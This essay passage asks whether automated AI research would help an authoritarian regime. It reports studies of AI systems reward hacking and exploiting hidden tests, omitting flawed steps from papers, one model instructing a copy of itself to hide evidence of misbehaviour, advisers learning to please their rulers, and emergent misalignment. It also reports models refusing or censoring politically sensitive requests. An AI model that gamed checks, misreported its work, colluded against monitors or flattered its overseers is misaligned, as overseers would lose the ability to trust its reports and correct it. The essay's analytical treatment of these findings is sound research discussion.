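The reply mostly holds for training AI models. Software can be copied exactly, failed experiments can usually be spotted within hours or days, and practice requires little besides compute. A regime that had lost its experienced engineers could get much of their know-how from published reports and even more from a good model. It would then depend less on its own engineers and more on whoever makes the models.

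In laboratory biology, many people can teach the routine techniques, so a country that loses a few experts does not lose those techniques, and AI might help a small teaching staff train more people. For rare techniques that only a handful of laboratories have mastered, an AI model will probably only be able to pass on what has been written about them, until robots can do the same work and record it.

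Advanced chipmaking still needs many experienced people in different companies and countries. AI may well speed up parts of the work, such as designing optics or tracing faults, but someone has to make the mirrors, and so far even China has had to hire people who had worked on the machines before. This dependence on people also limits what a regime can do with know-how that comes as a file, because the best models run on chips it can't make.

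## Telling whether automated research has worked

Suppose a regime has the models, the chips and the know-how, and one of its AI systems reports a training method that needs only half the usual compute. The laboratory's staff check the result, an official passes it up to the ministry, and the leadership pays for a large training run using the method. If the method doesn't work, the run is wasted unless somebody along the way finds out and says so.

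The results of human research are also reported through intermediaries, and fear has led people to falsify reports before, as when local officials in Mao's China claimed harvests that did not exist. With automation, a machine writes the first report, and there are far more reports to check.

### What the system reports

Developers train AI systems partly by scoring their attempts at a task and strengthening whatever behaviour scored well. This can teach a system to earn the score without doing the intended work, which is called reward hacking. If a programming task has hidden tests, a system can write a program that works, or find the tests and write a program that passes only those. Training strengthens both behaviours equally unless somebody notices the difference.

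In June 2026, METR tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. Its usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. But METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy the task did not allow. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

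The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The lowest of the three figures is about a day and a half of work and the highest is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considered none of them robust. It thought the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art, judging by other test scores and the long-term trend.

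A laboratory that could not detect the cheating would count it as success, so it would have only the highest figure. That figure would be badly inflated even before any official had a reason to exaggerate it.

### Errors that a finished paper hides

AI systems can also produce misleading research without breaking into anything. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems that carry out a whole study and write the paper. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that it could not have been in the systems' training data. They also flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a legitimate method should score no more than about 80% or 70%.

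Neither system used the test answers during training. But one run reported 71% where the ceiling was 70%, and its code showed that it had used only part of the test data. Another run had made up its own dataset to save time. The finished papers mentioned neither decision.

Luo and colleagues also examined how the systems chose which experiments to write up. They reversed the test scores of five candidate studies, so that the one that had done worst in training had the best test score. Both systems favoured high test scores even when the other results were weak. This matters because a system that tries many methods will usually find one that looks good by luck. If 20 useless methods each have a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

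Such flaws are very hard to detect from the paper alone. In the 2025 study, an AI auditor correctly judged whether the work was flawed 51% of the time when it saw only the papers, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Half the cases were flawed, so guessing would score 50%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports newer figures from the same research, 53.7% and 81.5%.

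An auditor's access to logs and code matters to a regime deciding what to fund. Suppose the regime's agents try 100 ideas, of which 10 work, and report success for those 10 and for 27 of the failures. Without an audit, 27% of the reported successes are real. If an auditor reads only the papers and is right 53.7% of the time about good and bad results alike, only 30% of the results that pass will be real. If the auditor also has the logs and code and is right 81.5% of the time, the share rises to 62%.

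Newer models still have this fault. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine AI agents each attempted 15 open research problems, and only 21 of the 135 resulting papers passed an integrity check. Six agents failed the check on every problem, but the best failed it on only four, so the fault may not be permanent.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 256 numbers from 18 of those papers back to the agents' files. Roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. The obvious check, searching the files for each number, would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. Staff using this check could therefore miss most of these errors and tell the ministry in good faith that nearly everything was in order.

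### Checking more than anyone can read

The staff who check results also have to keep up with the volume of output. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates that 10,000 agents could produce about a trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one), roughly 10,000 times what 1,000 full-time researchers could read. A small programme would have the same problem, because at Lermen's rates one agent running all day produces about 1,000 times as much as one person can read.

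The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a good supervisor does not need to read a researcher's every thought. But the audits by Luo and colleagues suggest that reading only the final report is not enough. Lermen adds that people who watch a competent machine tend to stop checking after the first few results are right.

There are signs of this in software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines more than 2,000 open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183%, while human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. Around 80% of changes with no detectable AI use still had a human reviewer, so people were apparently approving code with less discussion. Fewer comments could also mean better code, and practices inside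 AI companies may differ. But the paper quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question staff about a piece of work, without letting them use AI to answer, and stop the work if nobody understands it. Few audits would be needed. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The idea is untried, and it depends on staff being able to admit ignorance safely. Bodkin and colleagues insist that a failed audit must not harm anyone's career. In a regime that punishes failure, staff would have a strong reason to hide what they did not understand.

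The regime could instead have other AI systems do the checking, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21. By the standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, so these ten are equivalent to about 3.5. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise the figure above 1 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.8. The correlation was stronger among the accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different companies.

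*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that when a model grades another model and both arrive at the same wrong answer, the grader marks it as correct, which inflates the score. The effect is strongest for weaker models and models from the same developer, so a regime that used one downloaded model both to do its research and to grade that research would be about as exposed to it as possible. Using several developers' models should help, but *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

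AI reviewers have other weaknesses that would matter to a regime. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites audits in which automated reviewers overrated papers written by AI and penalised critical statements and warnings about risks. A laboratory that used them could therefore discourage bad news even if nobody in charge wanted that.

### What reaches the leader

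An official who received all three of METR's figures could mislead a leader without inventing anything, because the official could truthfully describe how each was calculated. If the leader punishes people for disappointing results, the official is likely to report 270 hours and omit the explanation of how METR counted cheating. An honest official would say that the test had failed to measure the model, and an impatient leader would blame the people who ran the test.

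This is a guess about how officials would behave, and open societies have similar pressures. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Still, METR published all three figures, and anyone who distrusted the highest one could dispute it publicly.

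The leader's spending can then make the reports less accurate. If the leader funds the laboratories with the best figures, those that look hard for cheating will lose money to those that don't. Over time the leader may have fewer honest laboratories to listen to, even without dismissing anyone for honesty.

False results also accumulate when each model helps to build the next. Suppose every new model is 10% better than the last but is reported to be 30% better. After five models, the leadership believes its AI is 3.7 times as good as when it started, but the true figure is 1.6. It may have based a weapons programme or a war plan on abilities its AI does not have.

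### Repression spoils the data

Even a truthful report can be wrong if its data are false. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) challenged the popular idea that AI would give autocrats the accurate information they have always lacked. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) summarises their argument that officials manipulate the figures on which their careers depend, and that machine learning does not remove their reasons for doing so. Machine learning can also reinforce its own biases. A system that predicts unrest in a district may send more police there, and the extra arrests they make then seem to confirm the prediction. Such errors may persist where few people can criticise the system openly. Farrell presents these claims as plausible, not established.

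The political scientist Eddie Yang tested whether repression makes AI less accurate at censorship, using 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a Chinese company's censorship model. People who fear punishment censor themselves, so a model trained on their posts learns what they will say in public but little about what they really think. The AI was less accurate where there had been more repression, and its accuracy fell further in crises, according to Yang's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

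Adding more censored data hardly helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which Chinese censors did not control, helped significantly. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes this as one half of a two-way flow, in which democracies supply useful data for repressive AI while censorship and propaganda affect AI built in democracies. A closed regime's AI may therefore depend on free people abroad even when the regime has silenced its own people.

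Foreign data can replace only some of what is missing. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) notes that people inside China use coded language that rarely appears on Western platforms, and that human censors still make the final decision in ambiguous cases. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist who hopes that dissidents can outwit the censors, but his account is compatible with Yang's results, since foreign data could still improve a model.

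Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the problem. This argument applies to some research much more than to the rest. A regime's AI agents can improve a training method using foreign code and text that its censors have never touched. But to study crop yields or an epidemic, they need figures from local officials and doctors, who may be afraid to report the truth. Checking the agents' logs would not reveal that a figure was already false when the work began.

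A lack of accurate information may harm a ruler's research more than it harms the ruler. In *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) re-examine the theory that repression makes autocrats less secure by hiding discontent. They note that heavy repression also leaves the opposition unsure how popular the ruler is. That could help a ruler stay in power, but an agricultural programme based on false harvest figures would still fail.

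### Results that check themselves

Some research is much easier to check. If an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small program can verify every step, and a minister who knows no mathematics could run that program. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), automated systems already outperform human experts on some problems where results are evaluated by a program, such as a set of software tests or a tool that measures how fast code runs.

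Automatic checks are a good reply to much of the argument so far, because a regime does not need a culture of open criticism to find out whether a program runs faster. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on automatically scored tasks of this kind. An automatic check is reliable only if it measures what the regime wants and the AI system cannot interfere with it. Keeping the tests on a separate computer would be an easy way to prevent some cheating, though someone would still have to check the system's submissions for exploits.

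Simple safeguards can help a lot. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. The gap between claimed and verified success closed once the surrounding software required verification before accepting a claim. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that uses no AI, and human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers they evaluated. Most of the uncertified numbers in their samples were also traceable, so staff would still have to examine the numbers it didn't certify. The checker also cannot assess the quality of the experiment.

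Fields differ in how cheaply and objectively a regime can check the results.

| Field | Available check | Cost | Where honest people still matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A program verifies the proof | Usually low | Confirming that the formal statement means what people think it means |
| Software and codebreaking | The program runs, or the message becomes readable | Low | Writing the tests and looking for ways to cheat them |
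| AI training methods | Train models with and without the new method, and compare them on unseen tasks | Low for small models, high for large ones | Judging whether a result from a small model justifies a large run |
| Missiles | Fire at a target | High | Making the test realistic and reporting the misses |
| Medicine and farming | Treat patients or grow the crop | Months or years | Recording deaths and failed harvests accurately |
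| Economic policy and public opinion | No single agreed test | Varies | Collecting the data and interpreting them |

Success in AI research is fairly easy to judge. The regime could compare its own model with a free foreign one on tasks that neither has seen, and a large difference would be hard to hide. The main difficulty is that a full-size test could occupy all of a poor regime's chips for months. The regime would have to decide based on small experiments, and somebody would need to warn the leadership if the results were unlikely to hold at a larger scale.

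An AI system's honesty and obedience are much harder to test than its capabilities. Lermen points out that capabilities research has clear measures, such as solving a mathematics problem, while qualities such as not deceiving people are hard to define or score. A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Automated research would help a fanatical regime least in making its AI loyal, which the regime would care about a great deal.

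Missile tests are at the other extreme, because an AI cannot fake an impact. But officials choose the range, the weather and the target. If they test only in easy conditions, the leadership may not find out how the missile performs in difficult conditions until a war.

### An adviser without a career

A ruler might trust an AI more than an official about results that are hard to check. An AI adviser has no job or family to lose, and the ruler could question it in private without ministers in between. It could also read all the logs and code, and access to these greatly improved the audits by Luo and colleagues. Even officials who never spoke to it might report more honestly if they knew it would read the original records.

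Many autocrats evidently want honest information, at least for themselves. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials may read. A ruler who pays for secret polls might well pay for an AI that gives frank answers, and on technical questions it could be better than any source he has now.

But an AI adviser can learn in training to please the ruler, much as an official learns to over a career. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses what the company calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. If the ruler's engineers retrain the adviser each time it gives an unwelcome answer, it will probably learn to give welcome ones. The engineers also have careers to protect, and they can influence the adviser's answers by choosing its instructions or the files it sees.

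The adviser might also protect the system it is supposed to check. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught such behaviour, but said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to hide it. A ruler who saw no problems would face the same uncertainty, probably with staff who were less skilled at investigating it.

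A sensible ruler would test the adviser before trusting it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends measuring each AI judge's errors against known correct answers. The ruler could have 50 results checked, show the adviser the failures and successes mixed together, and see which failures it catches. This would need only a few people, but they would have to check the results without relying on the adviser and include failures from the ruler's favourite projects.

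## Whether one AI can follow a doctrine and still reason honestly

An AI adviser might learn to flatter its ruler without anybody intending it. A fanatical regime would probably also teach its AI the official doctrine on purpose, but it would still want accurate answers about engines, crops and enemy armies. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that such a regime may lose to rivals whose AIs seek the truth. But it also suggests the AIs may copy their masters' habit of compartmentalising, showing users ideological conformity while "secretly reasoning empirically".

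The users in that sentence are the fanatics themselves, so they would own an AI that hides its conclusions from them. They would be better off with one that recited doctrine to the public and answered their engineers honestly. The essay contains no evidence for either outcome, but there is now some from China, where developers must build political rules into their models. This evidence is about a mild case, because China is not fanatical under the essay's classification and its rules mostly cover politics and history.

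### Four ways to teach a model doctrine

Since 2023, China has required AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, describes how the authorities check compliance. A developer submits 2,000 test questions, and its model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by staying within approved limits. The model may refuse at most 5% of the harmless questions. The developer must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords.

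The most thorough way to meet such rules is to filter the text from which a model first learns. If a developer removes every account of a famine, nobody can get the model to describe it, but the model also can't use it to understand why harvests fail. Some text is missing even without a developer's decision to remove it. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) points out that decades of censorship have left gaps in the Chinese text available for training. Foreign models may be affected too, as Yang and Roberts argued. Fortune (2026) reports on a *Nature* paper about Chinese media in an open training dataset, though the presence of that media does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models.

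A developer can instead fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the answers it should give. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) argues that geopolitical bias enters models during this later training and not through the original data. Fine-tuning is cheap and leaves most of what the model knows in place, but the model may learn something broader than the developer meant to teach.

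Standing instructions, which the model receives with every question, are even easier to remove. They don't change the model's parameters, so a laboratory running its own copy could leave them out.

A filter outside the model can also block its answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics through the company's own service, which sometimes returned an error message instead of an answer. Such a filter doesn't harm the model's reasoning, but one that works by keywords could block a geologist's question about rocks in Tibet.

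### Whether narrow training spreads

The main reason to worry about fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful replies about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming, saying for example that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful replies to these questions.

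*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. After the model was trained on risky financial data, its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on a separate test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. If training on doctrine had the same effect, a laboratory would have most reason to fear the drop in honesty.

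The damage is uneven, however. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how badly it would do on particular questions afterwards. A regime with staff who could do this kind of work might therefore be able to predict which subjects a doctrine would damage.

None of these experiments taught a model a political doctrine, and one of Betley's controls suggests that training on doctrine might do less harm. In that control, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and the model did not become misaligned even though it saw the same flawed programs. The deceit in the original examples seems to have caused the misalignment more than the flaws did. A developer who trained a model to recite doctrine openly, as the state's spokesman, might therefore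 avoid the problem. Training it to assert falsehoods as plain fact would be closer to the experiments that produced misalignment. But this is a large extrapolation from a control about computer code.

### The DeepSeek code study

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported what looked like a case of political training making a model worse at programming. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, which the company ran from the published weights so that no outside filter could interfere. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks under 121 descriptions of who the code was for, none of which had any bearing on the tasks, and repeated each combination five times. A second AI model judged whether each program was vulnerable, and was right in 91% of the 85 cases that a person also checked.

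With no description, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. In some of these cases it planned the whole program in its reasoning, then replied with a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code. It suggests that political training may have taught R1 to associate certain names with bad things, a form of emergent misalignment, but says it doesn't have enough information to know.

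The result is open to doubt. The security site Lawfare suspects CrowdStrike of picking its most striking case, because the company gives the rate for only one very specific scenario. This is a serious worry because R1 wrote 250 programs for each of 121 descriptions, so the worst rate could reach about 25% by luck even if no description had any effect. CrowdStrike says mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong had statistically significant effects, but its report does not include the calculations. CrowdStrike also sells security products, so it gains from publicity about such flaws.

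Party doctrine may not be the cause even if the effect is real. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises earlier results from CrowdStrike in which R1 also wrote worse code for the Islamic State. Most developers train their models not to help terrorists, so ordinary safety training could produce the same pattern.

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, seems to be the only published replication. It tried four approaches, one of which used 282 samples from an established security test, and found no noticeable difference between politically sensitive prompts and ordinary ones. This result is not decisive either. The closest copy of CrowdStrike's design had 100 programs per prompt, which would detect a rise from 19% to 27% in the share of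 vulnerable programs less than a third of the time. Its judge also rated about 85% of the programs from ordinary prompts as vulnerable, which left little room for a rise.

*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) found that ordinary context, such as saying the code was for a hospital or a nuclear plant, made no significant difference across six models, including R1. It did not test political names. The result suggests that irrelevant details do not generally affect the code, so if CrowdStrike's effect is real, something about those particular names must cause it.

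CrowdStrike's explanation also fits badly with another study of the same family of models. CrowdStrike found that the effect was often stronger in a smaller model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. But *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that this smaller model censored only 0.15% of 10,030 questions that R1 censors. If censorship training had caused the bad code, the effect should have mostly disappeared along with the censorship.

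The practical harm to a regime would depend on which projects mention the sensitive names. Engineers writing missile software have no reason to mention Falun Gong, but police who want software to track its members do. CrowdStrike tested code for organisations run by such groups, not code for use against them, so nobody knows whether the police would get worse programs.

### Obedient models that are good at mathematics

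Chinese models are the best evidence that doctrine and technical competence can go together. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time and BaiChuan about 60%, while no foreign model refused more than 3%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Yet GLM-5.2, a later Chinese model, almost matched GPT-5.5 on the competition mathematics problems mentioned earlier. It did much worse on the unpublished programming test, but a shortage of chips could explain that at least as well as political training.

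A small experiment by Naseh and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of doctrine than comparisons between companies, which differ in too many other ways. They fine-tuned a small model on 1,000 examples of reasoning, then repeated the training with up to 30 censored answers about Taiwan mixed in. With 30, the model censored its answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. It scored 43% on difficult science questions, compared with 42% without the censored examples. Its mathematics score was 81% instead of 85%, but a single censored example lowered the score about as much, so the drop may just be variation between training runs.

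The experiment did have a worrying side effect. When R1 censors an answer, it usually skips its normal written reasoning, and the small model learned to do the same. With more censored examples, it more often answered biology, chemistry and physics questions without reasoning. It also began to censor other political topics. Naseh and colleagues note that an answer without reasoning is not necessarily wrong, but such models owe much of their accuracy on hard problems to reasoning. A regime's developers might avoid this side effect by writing examples in which the model reasons first and then gives the official answer.

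Censorship can also leave a model's knowledge largely intact. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. Over ten attempts at each question, one model gave 26% of the relevant facts. After further training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it gave 73%. The extra training contained none of those facts, so the model must already have learned them.

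The censored models could also recognize their own false statements. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a model its own answers as if another model had written them, it judged their truth almost as accurately as an uncensored model did. This is close to the outward conformity that the fanaticism essay imagined, but it is easy to expose, since a minister could ask such a model for the official answer and then ask how much of it was true. The result may somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered correctly, and no method eliminated every false answer.

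However, if a minister can get the truth out of the model, so can a citizen with a copy of it. A regime could prevent this by removing the forbidden facts from the training data, but then its own scientists could not get them from the model either. Shallow doctrine does little harm to research but is easy to get around. To stop everyone from getting around it, the regime has to make the doctrine so deep that the model loses knowledge.

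### Where the dogma lies

A ban on discussing Tiananmen doesn't hinder a metallurgist's work. For its 2026 study, CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. The models generally answered questions about food, geography and most economic and technological subjects without political distortion. On politically sensitive subjects, Kimi K2.5 replaced the answer with official Chinese positions about a third of the time, whichever country the question was about. When CEIAS asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi soon turned to the Chinese Communist Party's leadership and its commitment to peaceful development. A Chinese diplomat who relied on such a model to predict Australia's behaviour could therefore get his own government's positions instead. The rates are approximate because CEIAS reached the models through an intermediary service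 and used another AI to score the answers.

Scientists who work in English may encounter less of this than the public does. On the ten most sensitive topics, GLM-5 inserted official positions in 8% of its English answers and 62% of its Mandarin ones. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused to answer a very high share of questions asked in Russian about political figures.

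Doctrine does far more damage when it concerns the subject of the research. In 1948 the Soviet Union officially rejected genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who taught that plants pass on characteristics they acquire from their surroundings. An AI that sincerely followed Lysenko would expect wheat that had survived a cold winter to have hardier descendants. It would plan years of field trials on that basis and blame each failure on poor technique. Even excellent statistical skills would not help it much if doctrine ruled out the right conclusion.

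A doctrine about physics might be easier to work around. Clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, as relativity predicts, and without a correction, position errors would grow by about 11 kilometres a day. A regime that banned relativity could still have its AI apply the correction under another name. This works for a result that somebody has already found, but to find a new one, the AI would have to take the banned theory seriously enough to work out what else it predicts.

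The belief that the leader is never wrong would be the hardest to contain because it could affect any subject. He may announce a new steel target or a miracle cure tomorrow, so developers couldn't list in advance the findings that would contradict him, as they could with forbidden events. The model would have to check every result against his latest speech. If its developers kept correcting it, it might learn to say whatever pleases the person in charge, as the ruler's adviser does, even about the metallurgist's experiments.

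### One model for the public and another for the laboratory

A regime could avoid much of this by having two models, an obedient one for the public and one without the doctrine for a small group of researchers. This is technically easy because a developer can fine-tune one copy of a model and leave another unchanged, and a regime can do the same with a foreign model it downloads. It could also remove forbidden knowledge completely from the public model while keeping it in the researchers' model. China's rules may already allow this, because Pan and Xu describe the security assessment as a condition for opening a service to the public.

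The research model could still be biased even if the regime had left it alone. In an experiment in Chupilkin's *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated identical policies substantially lower when the description said that China or Russia supported them instead of the United States or the European Union. An official who disliked a foreign model's findings could therefore blame foreign bias, sometimes correctly.

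Sooner or later, the research model will also produce a finding that contradicts the doctrine. Such a model in a Soviet laboratory in 1950 might have reported that Lysenko's wheat was no hardier than any other. The government would then have had much the same choices as it had with human geneticists. It could change its farming policy and admit that the doctrine was wrong, or suppress the report and accept the poor harvests. It could also retrain the model until the reports stopped, but then it would no longer have an honest research model.

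In some ways an AI is easier for a regime to manage than a scientist. It cannot emigrate or become a martyr, and the regime can read and delete anything it writes. Secrecy is probably enough when the regime can use a finding without anyone outside the laboratory noticing, as with the satellite correction. It helps much less when acting on the finding means changing policy in public, because every farmer would see that the orders had changed.

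Somebody also has to decide which questions go to the honest model. Stalin's government largely left its physicists alone while they built the bomb, but it imposed Lysenko's doctrine on its biologists. A cynical regime, which knows where its doctrine is false, could make this decision fairly well. A regime that sincerely believed Lysenko would see no reason to exempt wheat breeding, and would give the work to the obedient model.

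## Choosing what to research

A research programme can run only some of the studies that its staff or machines could propose, so somebody has to choose. Research taste, the skill of choosing well, includes knowing which problem deserves a year's work, which experiment would settle it, and when to give up on an idea that has failed a test.

Taste matters most when each test takes a long time. Suppose the poor regime with 800 chips for experiments needs all of them for 18 days to seriously test one new training idea. Its laboratory can then run about 20 tests a year. If the staff choose well and one idea in five works, they find four improvements a year on average and have about a 1% chance of finding none. If only one idea in twenty works, they find one a year on average and have a 36% chance of finding none. They would then need 80 tests, or four years, to find as many improvements as the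 better staff would in one year. But if each test took only an hour, the 60 extra tests would take two and a half days, and the difference in taste would hardly matter.

### Who had the ideas at OpenAI

For its November update, OpenAI gathered researchers' accounts of where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. According to Infobae, the pretraining staff (who work on the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and said AI had only helped to carry the ideas out.

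For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, pretraining researchers said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with some of the key insights. Another had thought of the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in safety monitoring and post-training (which shapes a model's behaviour after pretraining) credited people with every idea they named.

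This is a noticeable change in two months, though the evidence is a few people's recollections of their own work. They may overstate their own contribution because having ideas is their job, or Codex's because their employer sells it. In both Codex stories, a person recognised that the suggestion was good, so the stories don't show that an agent can tell its good ideas from its bad ones.

Some of OpenAI's staff said that agents lack research taste and produce sloppy work that people must review closely before trying it at a larger scale. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* cites a pretraining researcher who still felt better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all confident that this advantage would last.

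In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Jakub Pachocki predicts that a data centre will eventually do the work of a whole research laboratory, but says people should still be in charge and set the goals. In a fanatical regime, the people setting the goals might be ideologues.

### Two papers that agents could not write

OpenAI's researchers were there to steer their agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do without steering. To prevent the agents from looking up the answers, they used the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about describing and controlling the personas that a language model adopts, and the other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble the data it learned from. An agent running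 on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and a separate budget for chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The authors gave these papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and criticised badly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the experiments, and writing so dense that it was hard to tell what mattered.

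The agents had more trouble testing hypotheses than coming up with them. Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the graders' own early ones. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small sets of artificial or hand-picked examples and dropped any that failed. Each agent started with its most ambitious hypothesis, so it ended up with its least interesting one. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

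Criticism didn't help the agents much. The AI reviewer that Kirgis and colleagues built into the set-up never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that human graders later made. But it listed serious objections alongside minor ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole amount in just over two days but otherwise failed in much the same way.

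Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the lead researchers were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Stronger models have come out since, but if newer agents still give up on good ideas this easily, a regime without experienced researchers would have trouble noticing. It would receive a thorough report that a promising direction was a dead end, and nobody there would know that the test had been too small.

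### Whether AI narrows the search

Language models can also run out of different ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a model propose 4,000 ideas on each of several topics in language research, and found only about 200 distinct ones per topic. Experts who did not know where the ideas came from rated the best of the model's ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. In a follow-up a year later, other researchers carried out ideas from both sources, and ratings fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones.

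Using models from several companies may add less variety than expected. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Writing metaphors is different from planning research, but a regime could not assume that models from different companies would approach research differently.

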